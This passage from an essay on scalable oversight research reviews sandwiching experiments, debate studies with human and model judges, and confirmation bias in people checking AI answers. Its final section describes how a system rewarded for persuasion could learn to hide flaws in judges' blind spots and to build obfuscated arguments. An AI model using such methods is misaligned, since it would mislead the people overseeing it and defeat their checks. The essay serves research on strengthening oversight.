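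## Can non-experts reach answers that experts hold in reserve?

In the experiments so far, experts rated parts, graded nodes and replaced bad answers. Testing the fourth condition, that non-experts can judge the parts, requires an experiment in which experts contribute nothing until the end, usually one with a sandwiching design.

### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In one example, Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get only good medical advice from GPT-3, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, but also on outdated studies and ill-informed social media posts.

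The name refers to the model's position between two groups of people, above the non-experts and below the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure as two loops, one inside the other:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts do well and non-experts do badly. The model must have most of the necessary knowledge, but do clearly worse than the experts when someone simply asks it.
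2. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model. They may question it, prompt it or train it, but they can't use experts' help in any form, including anything that experts have already written.
3. They keep adjusting until they are convinced that the model does the task well. This is the inner loop.
4. Only then do the experts examine the model's work. They compare it with the work of a model trained under their own careful supervision.
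5. The researchers revise the method of oversight and run the inner loop again. This outer loop ends with a verdict on whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be.

The aim is a method that works the first time through the inner loop. Once a model surpasses every expert, nobody will be able to mark the result, so the people overseeing it will have no outer loop. Non-experts therefore have to get good work from the model and also recognise when they have done so, which makes the third step as important as the final score.

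### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried a simplified version with a chat model far weaker than today's. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. This encouraged them to try different strategies, but it meant they didn't have to judge for themselves whether they had succeeded.

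Participants answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from school to professional level. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, so a lack of time stood in for a lack of expertise.

Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues left out the best person in each group, who had scored 84% on MMLU or 89% on QuALITY unaided, because the design requires participants who score lower than the model. This also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

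| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on both MMLU and QuALITY. They closed 55% of the gap to expert performance on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. However, the expert score on MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the "experts" on QuALITY were people with no time limit.

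The participants were much worse at knowing when they were right. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to dispute them.

Some participants broke the questions into parts without being told to. They asked for definitions and single facts before mentioning the whole question, or asked whether each option was true or false and reset the conversation in between so that an earlier mistake couldn't affect the model's later answers. They reported that this helped. But everyone was free to choose a strategy, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from splitting the question.

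### Success without checking

Researchers can use sandwiching to evaluate any method of supervision, including those that don't break a judgement into parts, such as training a model on non-experts' labels. A good result shows that the method worked on those questions, but not that anyone judged the parts of an answer, because people can also do well by trusting a good model.

A short calculation shows how far trust could go on MMLU. Each question had four options, so an unaided score of 57.2% is what one would expect from a person who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. Suppose this person keeps the answers they know and copies the model on everything else, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions. Their score is then

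0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

The people who talked to the model scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and people are imperfect judges of what they know. Even so, someone could have matched the headline result without catching any of the model's mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed the transcripts. Participants who answered an MMLU question correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the correct answers, participants who answered correctly might be expected to have sent more messages. But hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so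 these figures don't show that talking to the model did harm.

The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. As models improve, people know fewer such things and eventually add nothing.

The results on QuALITY are more encouraging. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and accuracy, and few participants could have known the answers already, because they had no time to read the story. Many asked the model for a quote and then searched the text for it. A non-expert can check one part of an answer this way in seconds. It worked less well for questions such as those about the story's message, where participants found that the model invented things or relied on very weak evidence.

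### Separating checking from trust

To tell the explanations apart, an experiment needs at least four arms with the same questions and the same amount of time.

| Arm | What happens | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | People answer without the model | The starting point |
| Model alone | Researchers record the model's best answer | The score for complete deference |
| Free conversation | People question the model however they like | Against the first two arms: whether people and model together beat either one |
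| Part by part | People judge each part, and a person or a fixed rule combines the judgements | Against free conversation: whether splitting the question helps |

Researchers can also calculate a fifth score without recruiting anyone else. If people first answer every question unaided and state their confidence, researchers can keep the confident answers and use the model's answers for the rest. If people who converse with the model don't score higher than this combination, the conversation has added little.

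In the part-by-part arm, participants should not learn the model's overall verdict before they judge a part. In the stroke trial, someone who knows that the model rated the evidence as convincing has a reason to pass every part. They would then be deferring to the model on each part instead of once on the overall verdict.

The most informative score is accuracy on the questions that the model gets wrong. Someone who always defers to the model scores zero on these, however good the model is. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because it can rise while accuracy on these questions falls, as it did in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Measuring this score requires more questions as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, researchers need 2,000 questions to find 100 that it gets wrong.

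*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a different measure, based on how much higher a method scores a truthful AI system than a deceptive one. A judge who accepts whatever they hear gives both systems the same score, so the method gets no credit for the judge's deference.

### Two studies in which people did no better than the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that participants would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the model's initial answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

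In the first study, 192 participants answered four questions each. They made a guess, talked to GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without other AI systems. About half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. A separate group of ten did online research without seeing any AI answer.

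| Study | Arm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | People's initial guesses | 55% |
| First | Model alone | 75% |
| First | Conversation with the model | 69% |
| First | Conversation, plus arguments for both options | 73% |
| Second | Online research only | 73% |
| Second | Model alone | 75% |
| Second | Model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | The same, plus six research questions | 73% |

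No arm beat the model. In the first study, people who only talked to it did significantly worse than if they had accepted its initial answer every time. Reporting only the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that participants closed would obscure this. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which is 36% of the gap if experts would score 100%. Always accepting the model's answer would have closed 44%.

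In the first study, each participant had one question that the model initially answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants still reached the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from the model's replies, or both. Participants who had read arguments for both options did better on these questions. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up.

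In the second study, online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had concluded that it must be correct. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the answer whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it. Decomposition carries the same risk, because a wrong answer may contain five true claims and one false one, and a person who checks the true ones will feel reassured.

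The six research questions were the closest thing in either study to a decomposition tree. For a Lojban translation, for example, they covered the exact meaning of each of the two verbs that distinguished the options. But they were a poor decomposition. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions accompanying the model's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. Participants had also seen the model's verdict before they began, and could ignore any of the questions. Among the first 67 participants, those with the questions did slightly worse (72%) than those without them (74%). The other 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, and the questions made no clear difference to their results.

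Recchia and colleagues also tried an automated version. One model split the material into facts that a web search could check, a program checked each fact, and the model combined the results. This was no more accurate than asking a model directly.

Two of the ten people who did research without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answers lowered anyone's score, but non-experts evidently differ a great deal in how well they can check things. The results of a sandwiching study with a handful of participants may therefore depend mostly on who took part.

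These results are evidence against simple methods. The second study was large enough to detect a gain of about eight points, so it would probably have caught a big improvement. But nobody tested a debate of several rounds, or had people judge parts without knowing the verdict. In *Confirmation Bias*, the shorter published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write that their findings provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They also expect the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or the answers are easier to evaluate.

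### Splitting a website into small decisions

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested a method that splits the non-expert's task. The user wants a website but can't write the detailed requirements that a professional would. From a one-line request, such as a site for sharing recipes, a model draws up a tree of topics. At each leaf, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The model records these preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. At the end, a strong model writes the requirements document.

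Zhou and colleagues scored the result against target documents, which they wrote based on real websites and broke into separate requirements. An AI judge measured the share of these requirements that the new document satisfied. In the main experiment of 37 cases, another AI model played the user and had access to the target.

| Model writing the document | No interaction | Free conversation | Tree of small decisions |
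|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The tree did best with all three models. The paper's headline gain of 54% compares Gemini's result with free conversation, which did worse than no interaction. Compared with no interaction, the gain was 19%. For Claude, the tree added only about two percentage points.

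This study includes the comparison arms that the confirmation-bias experiments lacked, and it suggests that a series of small questions can draw out information that open conversation misses. Some of the gain came from the form of the questions. For the part of the document about core functions, Zhou and colleagues report that multiple-choice questions gave an improvement of 4.7% without the tree and 11.7% with a tree that a small model kept up to date.

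But the leaves are questions about what the user wants, and the user is the authority on that. A user can't be wrong about whether visitors should be able to comment on recipes in the way that a non-expert can be wrong about whether doctors could guess the next patient's treatment. The experiment therefore tests whether small questions help people state a preference. It provides much less evidence about whether they help people judge an expert's claim.

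The simulated user could also consult the whole target document, which few real customers have in mind. Zhou and colleagues hired one real non-expert for ten cases, and the scores again rose as that person answered more questions. They also trained a model on the simulated user's reactions, which the 2022 experiment did not do. Penalising the model for questions that the simulated user didn't care about raised its average score from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding rewards based on the target document raised it to 55.9%.

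### Listening to two experts who disagree

Jurors often have to choose between experts who know more than they do. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) recreated this situation in *Competition in the Courtroom* with mathematics problems, which have known answers. Students had 60 seconds to choose between two options. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank.

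For each problem, the experimenters picked two participants to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned money when the remaining participants, the students, answered correctly, and the other earned money when they answered wrongly. Both experts were free to lie, and everyone knew how the experts were paid, but the students didn't know which expert was which.

In the simplest condition, each expert just named an answer. In another, the experts also gave reasons, taking three turns each, and the students read a transcript. In others, any expert who lied paid a fine. Boudreau and McCubbins split the students into a weaker and a stronger half by their math scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test. They called a problem hard if fewer than half of the unaided students had solved it. The table gives estimated earnings per problem.

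| Condition | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Experts name answers | $0.07 | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Experts also give reasons | $0.27 | $0.34 | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| $1 fine for lying | $0.28 | $0.32 | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| $15 fine for lying | $0.35 | $0.36 | $0.53 | $0.40 |

(One figure is above the 50 cents that anyone could earn because these are estimates from a statistical model.)

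Hearing two experts name answers did not help the weaker students, but hearing them give reasons tripled those students' earnings. Reasons seem to have helped both weaker and stronger students by about 18 cents, leaving the gap between them at 7 cents, the same as without experts. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reasons closed the gap, because the difference was not statistically significant when experts gave reasons. The same difference was significant without experts because that estimate was much more precise. The fines did seem to narrow the gap.

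On hard problems, reasons were no better than bare answers. Students earned $0.12 on hard problems and $0.45 on easy ones, which would mean that 62% and 95% of their answers were correct if every student had answered every problem. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that students couldn't follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the two experts ended up accusing each other of lying. For oversight, this implies that argument helps non-experts most on problems they could almost solve alone. However, the students saw whole arguments and had one minute to decide. A method that broke a hard problem into steps they could follow might have done better.

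The fines also worked on hard problems, even the $1 fine, which was much less than a successful liar could earn. But fining liars requires knowing who lied. The experimenters knew because they had the answers, which people who oversee a model on work beyond them do not have. Random checks would take less work, but their results were erratic. When the experimenters checked half of the time, students' earnings on hard problems were −$0.09 with no fine, $0.43 with a $1 fine and $0.14 with a $2 fine. There is no obvious reason for a larger fine to work less well, so individual figures in this experiment deserve some caution.

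The "experts" here were ordinary students who had seen the answer. Real expertise also includes knowing which objections matter. Experiments in which people judge debates between better-informed opponents come closer to testing that.

### When the experts are no longer ahead

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model. In 2022, this was easy to arrange, because the model's best MMLU score was 65.6% and experts were estimated to score 90%. The strongest models have since passed that estimate, so MMLU can no longer be used to sandwich them. Models are also overtaking experts in a growing number of professional fields.

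Once a model is as good as the experts, disagreeing with them no longer shows that the model is wrong. Suppose an expert answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. A method that always led non-experts to the truth would match the expert on only 90% of the questions, while one that gave all the same answers as the expert, including the mistakes, would match on 100%. Scoring against the expert would then favour the worse method. This problem is in addition to disagreement between experts, which already limits such scores.

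Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes. The first is the kind of task mentioned earlier, which experts can judge and non-experts cannot. Experts need to do less here than in the original design, since a model may produce a better analysis than any of them could write, provided they can still reliably tell a good analysis from a bad one. In the stroke trial, a statistician who would never have thought of a clever way to estimate the effect of the missing patients might still be able to confirm that it is sound.

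Results on such tasks may not apply to work that nobody can judge. A non-expert usually lacks knowledge that some human has and could explain, but a model that surpasses the experts may make mistakes unlike any human's or rely on arguments that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues expect both problems in automated research on AI safety.

Their second substitute is research that was completed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The researchers know the outcome, but the model can't have memorised it. For example, they could collect small trials of stroke drugs from before the cutoff and ask non-experts, working with the model, which findings would hold up in larger trials that reported later. The larger trials would show which answers were right, whether or not any expert had predicted them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts and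 AI agents research problems of this kind, varying how the team is organised and how people review the work, and measuring which arrangements reach the correct results.

This removes the limit on how good the model can be, but the model can't have open access to the web, where it might find the outcome. Only results from after the model's cutoff are usable, so each new model, with its later cutoff, leaves fewer problems to choose from. Older models allow more problems but are weaker. Research that people completed and published may also be tidier than research that failed.

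A later result is also a noisy measure of judgement. A careful reader can be right to find a small trial convincing and still see a larger one contradict it by chance, while someone who reasoned badly may guess right. Better judgement should lead to better predictions over a few hundred cases, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the parts of one verdict were sound. To test the parts, researchers would also need later evidence about them, such as an audit showing whether doctors had been able to guess the next patient's assignment.

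A third option is to hold back information instead of expertise, which the essay *automation collapse* calls parameterised sandwiching. People with extra context check a set of answers, and researchers then test whether a model reaches the same answers using feedback from people without that context. If the missing context is part of a text, anyone who has read the whole text can serve as the expert. This makes the experiment far cheaper, but the results apply to expertise only if missing text has similar effects to missing expertise.

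## Does hiding a text from the judge imitate a lack of expertise?

Researchers hide material from judges for two different purposes. Some test whether a judge can answer one part of a question without seeing the rest, as Ought did with film reviews. Others hide a text so that an ordinary reader can stand in for a non-expert. Two debaters read a story, and a reader who hasn't seen it judges their debate. This reader sees everything the debaters write, so success is no evidence that judges can handle the parts of an argument separately.

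### What a quotation can supply

A judge can probably make up for a missing text more easily than for a missing skill. Suppose a judge has not read the report of the stroke trial, and a debater quotes its statement that 40 patients left the drug group and 10 left the placebo group. If a program confirms that the quote is in the report, the judge knows those numbers as surely as the debater does.

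A judge who has never analysed a trial may have the whole report, read the same line and move on. One debater can tell them that the line undermines the result, and the other will reply that losing 2.5% of patients is normal. Quoting the report can't settle this, because it gives the numbers but not what they imply. The judge lacks the skill to do the necessary calculation or recognise a sound one.

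In one respect, though, hiding the text handicaps a judge more than a lack of expertise does. A non-expert with the full report can look up anything a debater claims about it, while a judge without the text depends entirely on what the debaters choose to quote. If nobody verified the quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

### Debates over hidden stories

The main experiments all used QuALITY, the set of story questions from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Most of the stories were obscure science fiction, so judges were unlikely to know the plots. The judges chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

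The earliest two experiments limited judges' access to the story instead of hiding it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one answer in up to 500 characters, supported by up to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to search the story and answer. With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%, but adding the arguments as well did not raise it further. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

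Each writer had argued without seeing the other side, so nobody had pointed out an opponent's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. They kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot, but the arguments still didn't help.

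*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the entire story from the judge, except for passages quoted during the discussion. The 19 participants, most of them from a university debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge then stated how likely each answer was and decided whether to continue. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, because an unlimited debate could reveal the whole story and remove the debaters' advantage. In consultancy, one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong half of the time.

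*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges were selected for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

The table gives the accuracy of human judges in each experiment. In the first two rows, judges in the "no arguments" column still saw the quotations.

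| Who argued | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, one turn each | 90 seconds | 72–74% | not tested | 68–72% |
| Writers, with counter-arguments | Up to 5 minutes | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Student debaters and others | None | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | None | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 drafts | None | 60% | 78% | 88% |

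Debate worked well when the judges couldn't read the story and the debaters were skilled. Michael and colleagues also tested the GPT-4 debaters of 2023, which often repeated quotations they had already used, and debate between them was no better than consultancy. Debate between humans worked even though the debaters revealed, on average, only 3.5% of a story.

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. This closed at least 70% of the gap between judges with and without the text, since people who had read the story could score at most 100%. Debate closed nearly all of the gap if readers would have scored 89%, as they did in earlier research, but that figure is probably an underestimate for these questions.

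### How much of the work did the quotations do?

Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It did worst when the debaters could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. Arguing gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Khan and colleagues read every debate transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer and recorded one or more causes for each mistake. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had picked poor quotations. In 26%, the right answer was hard to show with any quotation. The judge had made an invalid leap of logic in only 2%. The judges in this experiment had little trouble reasoning about the evidence once they had it, so we can learn little from it about judges who would struggle with that reasoning.

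Judges also gained nothing from asking questions between rounds, although this let them steer the debaters towards points they were unsure about. Extra rounds didn't help the model judges either. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the opening statements may already be enough to answer these questions. If so, the stories are a poor test of how well debaters expose flaws in each other's case.

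Both teams acknowledged limits to their results. Michael and colleagues wrote that they had addressed only "a limited notion of expertise gap". Khan and colleagues pointed out that future models may know things that no tool can easily cite or verify.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared hidden-text tasks with tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't read. Five sets, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no article, and the last used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides and weaker language models judged, so on the tasks without an article the judges had the same information as the debaters but less ability.

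When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with no help. But all the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the advantage mostly disappeared:

- GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately with debate than it answered alone (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically clear difference (p = 0.1).
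- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did better alone.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first two judges the most informative, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat.

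Weak debaters don't seem to explain the difference. Answering alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 84% of the questions with nothing hidden right, close to its 88% on those with an article. Part of the difference may come from how well the judges do without help. A judge without the article often has to guess, while one who can see the whole problem may already answer many questions correctly and so have less room to improve. Kenton and colleagues add that developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, so the format may have put the judges at a disadvantage.

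The judges also made a different kind of mistake. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 failed debates about logic puzzles, which consist of short chains of statements such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, but the judge couldn't recognise that the point was right. In the story debates, the honest side usually lost because the judge never saw the decisive quotation. The logic puzzle sample is small, and the judge was a model as strong as the debaters, so it shows how debate can fail when judges lack skill but not how often it would fail with people.

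A real gap in ability may also be necessary for debate to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used debate to produce training labels, and the judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise that paper as showing that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

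### Non-experts and unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested people without hiding any text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Participants recruited online picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that argued for one side, and answered again. Each person took part in one session, and the researchers kept a rough balance between people who began with the right general belief about the topic and those who began with the wrong one.

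The five human experiments produced 507 decisions, but the main result comes from the 92 people who read a debate and judged it alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Two more groups read a debate and answered again, then discussed the question either with other people or with two AI models. Their answers before the discussion measure the same effect.

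| What people did | Number of people | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, later talked to people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate, later talked to AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All who read a debate | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |
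| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Together, the three debate groups gained about 10 points, which is a safer estimate than 16 because the smallest group started well below 50% and had more room to improve. Across the three groups, 35% of the people who were wrong at first changed their minds after reading a debate, compared with 16% of those who were right, so they did not simply abandon their first answers and guess.

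Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. After their sessions, the 92 lone judges were 9 points more accurate than the 80 people who questioned a consultant. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without reading anything.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but did not improve their accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a related result from conversations with language models. When people were unsure of an answer, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths.

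Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though its drop was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that models gained little because they probably knew most of the facts from their training. If so, they were poor stand-ins for non-experts on these questions.

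The choice of claims limits the human result more than the sample size does. In one pair, the true claim is that a machine called Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, and the false one is that it was the first public petascale computer, a class a thousand times slower. The debaters had to tie their arguments to a general position, here that exascale computers do or don't exist yet. A judge who becomes convinced that they do can choose correctly without any expert skill. So the judges' disadvantage was still largely a lack of information, even though nobody hid a text from them. The debate was harder to judge than one about a hidden story mainly because the debaters had no verified quotations to prove the fact.

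Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are simple in structure and that no specialists checked the statements. Checking might have mattered, because one statement marked false is at least partly true. The statement was that the United States paid for research into supersonic airliners in the 1970s and then gave up on them, and Congress did fund such an aircraft until 1971.

Even on these simple questions, debate closed much less of the gap to expert performance than it did in the story debates of Khan and colleagues. Assuming experts would have scored 100%, debate closed about 20% of the gap across the three groups, compared with at least 70% in the story debates. Much else differed between the studies. For example, Khan and colleagues used selected judges who had practised for weeks. But one would expect such a difference if verified quotations had produced much of the improvement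 in the story debates.

### Scoring the disputed steps

These experiments score the final verdict, but seldom whether the judge was right about each point the debaters disputed. A verdict can be right for reasons unrelated to those points. When GPT-4 served as the consultant in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges could catch it lying and infer the answer. Their analysis of mistakes, like those of Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, covered only sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, so nobody checked how often judges misjudged a step and still reached the right verdict.

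Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, offer a useful way to think about the missing scores. They model a person who questions an AI system and accepts its claim only after enough small checks have passed. The outcome depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Their guarantees assume limits on both rates, so someone has to measure those rates for real people.

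We can't get those measurements from verdicts, because very different judges can have the same overall accuracy. Suppose that half of all arguments are sound, that each has five steps, and that an unsound argument has one faulty step. A judge accepts an argument only if every step passes. Suppose also that one judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and lets 30% of faulty ones through. This judge accepts 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of sound arguments and rejects 1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 76% of unsound ones. Another judge never rejects a sound step but lets 47% of faulty ones through. This judge accepts every sound argument but rejects only 53% of unsound ones. Both are right about 76% of the time, but the second is much worse at finding faults, which is the skill oversight needs.

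A version that scores the steps could use reports of clinical trials, with judges who have no statistical training but can read the whole report. It would go as follows:

1. Before the debate, each judge estimates how likely several claims about the trial are to be true. The researchers pick claims that the debaters are likely to dispute, such as that the missing patients could undo the result.
2. Two AI systems debate whether the trial shows that the drug works.
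3. The judge estimates the same claims again, along with any new ones on which the debaters disagreed, and then gives a verdict.
4. Held-out experts mark every disputed claim as true or false. They also mark which claims would change the verdict if they turned out the other way.

Comparing the two estimates would show whether the debate had improved the judge's view of each step. Rating the steps might itself make people judge more carefully, so a second group should give only a verdict. The experiment would also need the control arms that distinguish checking from deference, and enough cases to contain about 100 faulty steps. With that many, researchers could estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often judges accept a faulty step.

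Experts should also record what it takes to settle each claim. A verified quotation can settle how many patients left each group, but deciding whether the losses matter requires a calculation, and deciding whether doctors could guess the next patient's group may require experience. If debate improved judgements only on claims that a quotation could settle, its successes in experiments that hid a story from the judge would be a poor guide to how well it works on expert judgements.

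Kenton and colleagues used a method that could test this more directly. They ran one set of very difficult science questions with and without an expert's explanation that the debaters could quote but the judge couldn't see. The explanation also told the debaters the answer, so the comparison changed two things at once. A cleaner version would give the debaters the explanation every time but verify their quotations only half the time. The difference in how well judges did on each step would then measure the effect of verified quotation alone.

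In the original debate proposal, the judge has to settle only the point at which the argument ends, but Khan and colleagues had their judges read whole transcripts. To connect these experiments to decomposition, researchers could add an arm in which judges see only the last disputed claim and the material that bears on it. If they judged that claim as well as people who had read the entire debate, the experiment would show that non-experts can judge at least that part on its own.

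## Do the parts stay checkable when an argument is built to mislead?

The trees in most of these experiments came from authors who wanted the right answer. When a system is instead rewarded for convincing the judge, training makes it more likely to produce whatever kinds of tree win. Suppose that judges catch 90% of the faulty steps in honest trees, and that nearly all the faulty steps they miss are of one kind, such as a mistake in handling missing patients. If a system learns to rest every false verdict on a mistake of that kind, the judges will accept nearly all of its trees, even though the judges are as good at checking as before. The system can learn to do this without knowing about the weakness in advance, as long as it happens to make such mistakes a few times during training and wins.

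Accuracy on honest trees therefore can't establish the fifth condition, that the parts stay checkable when someone is trying to mislead.

### A flaw that nobody can find

The person who builds a misleading tree may not know where its flaw is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The rules were already designed to prevent simpler tricks. For example, a debater could challenge whether a set of true statements supported the opponent's conclusion. But a dishonest debater could still often argue for a wrong answer in so many plausible steps that neither debater could tell which step was flawed, though both knew the answer was wrong. Such arguments are called obfuscated arguments.

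A simplified version of one of their examples uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can prove that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor, which is false for exactly one range.

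The honest debater knows from the quick test that the answer is wrong, but doesn't know which range to challenge. When the debaters were counting primes below 1,000, the opponent could recount each half to see which was wrong, but nobody can do that here. Even if the judge could check a whole range, 100 random checks would have only a 10% chance of finding the false claim.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, because that would also reject sound ones. If an honest debater gives a correct argument with 1,000 steps, the opponent can say that one of them is probably wrong without saying which. Checking a few steps will rarely distinguish this argument from an unsound one, in which almost every step is also right.

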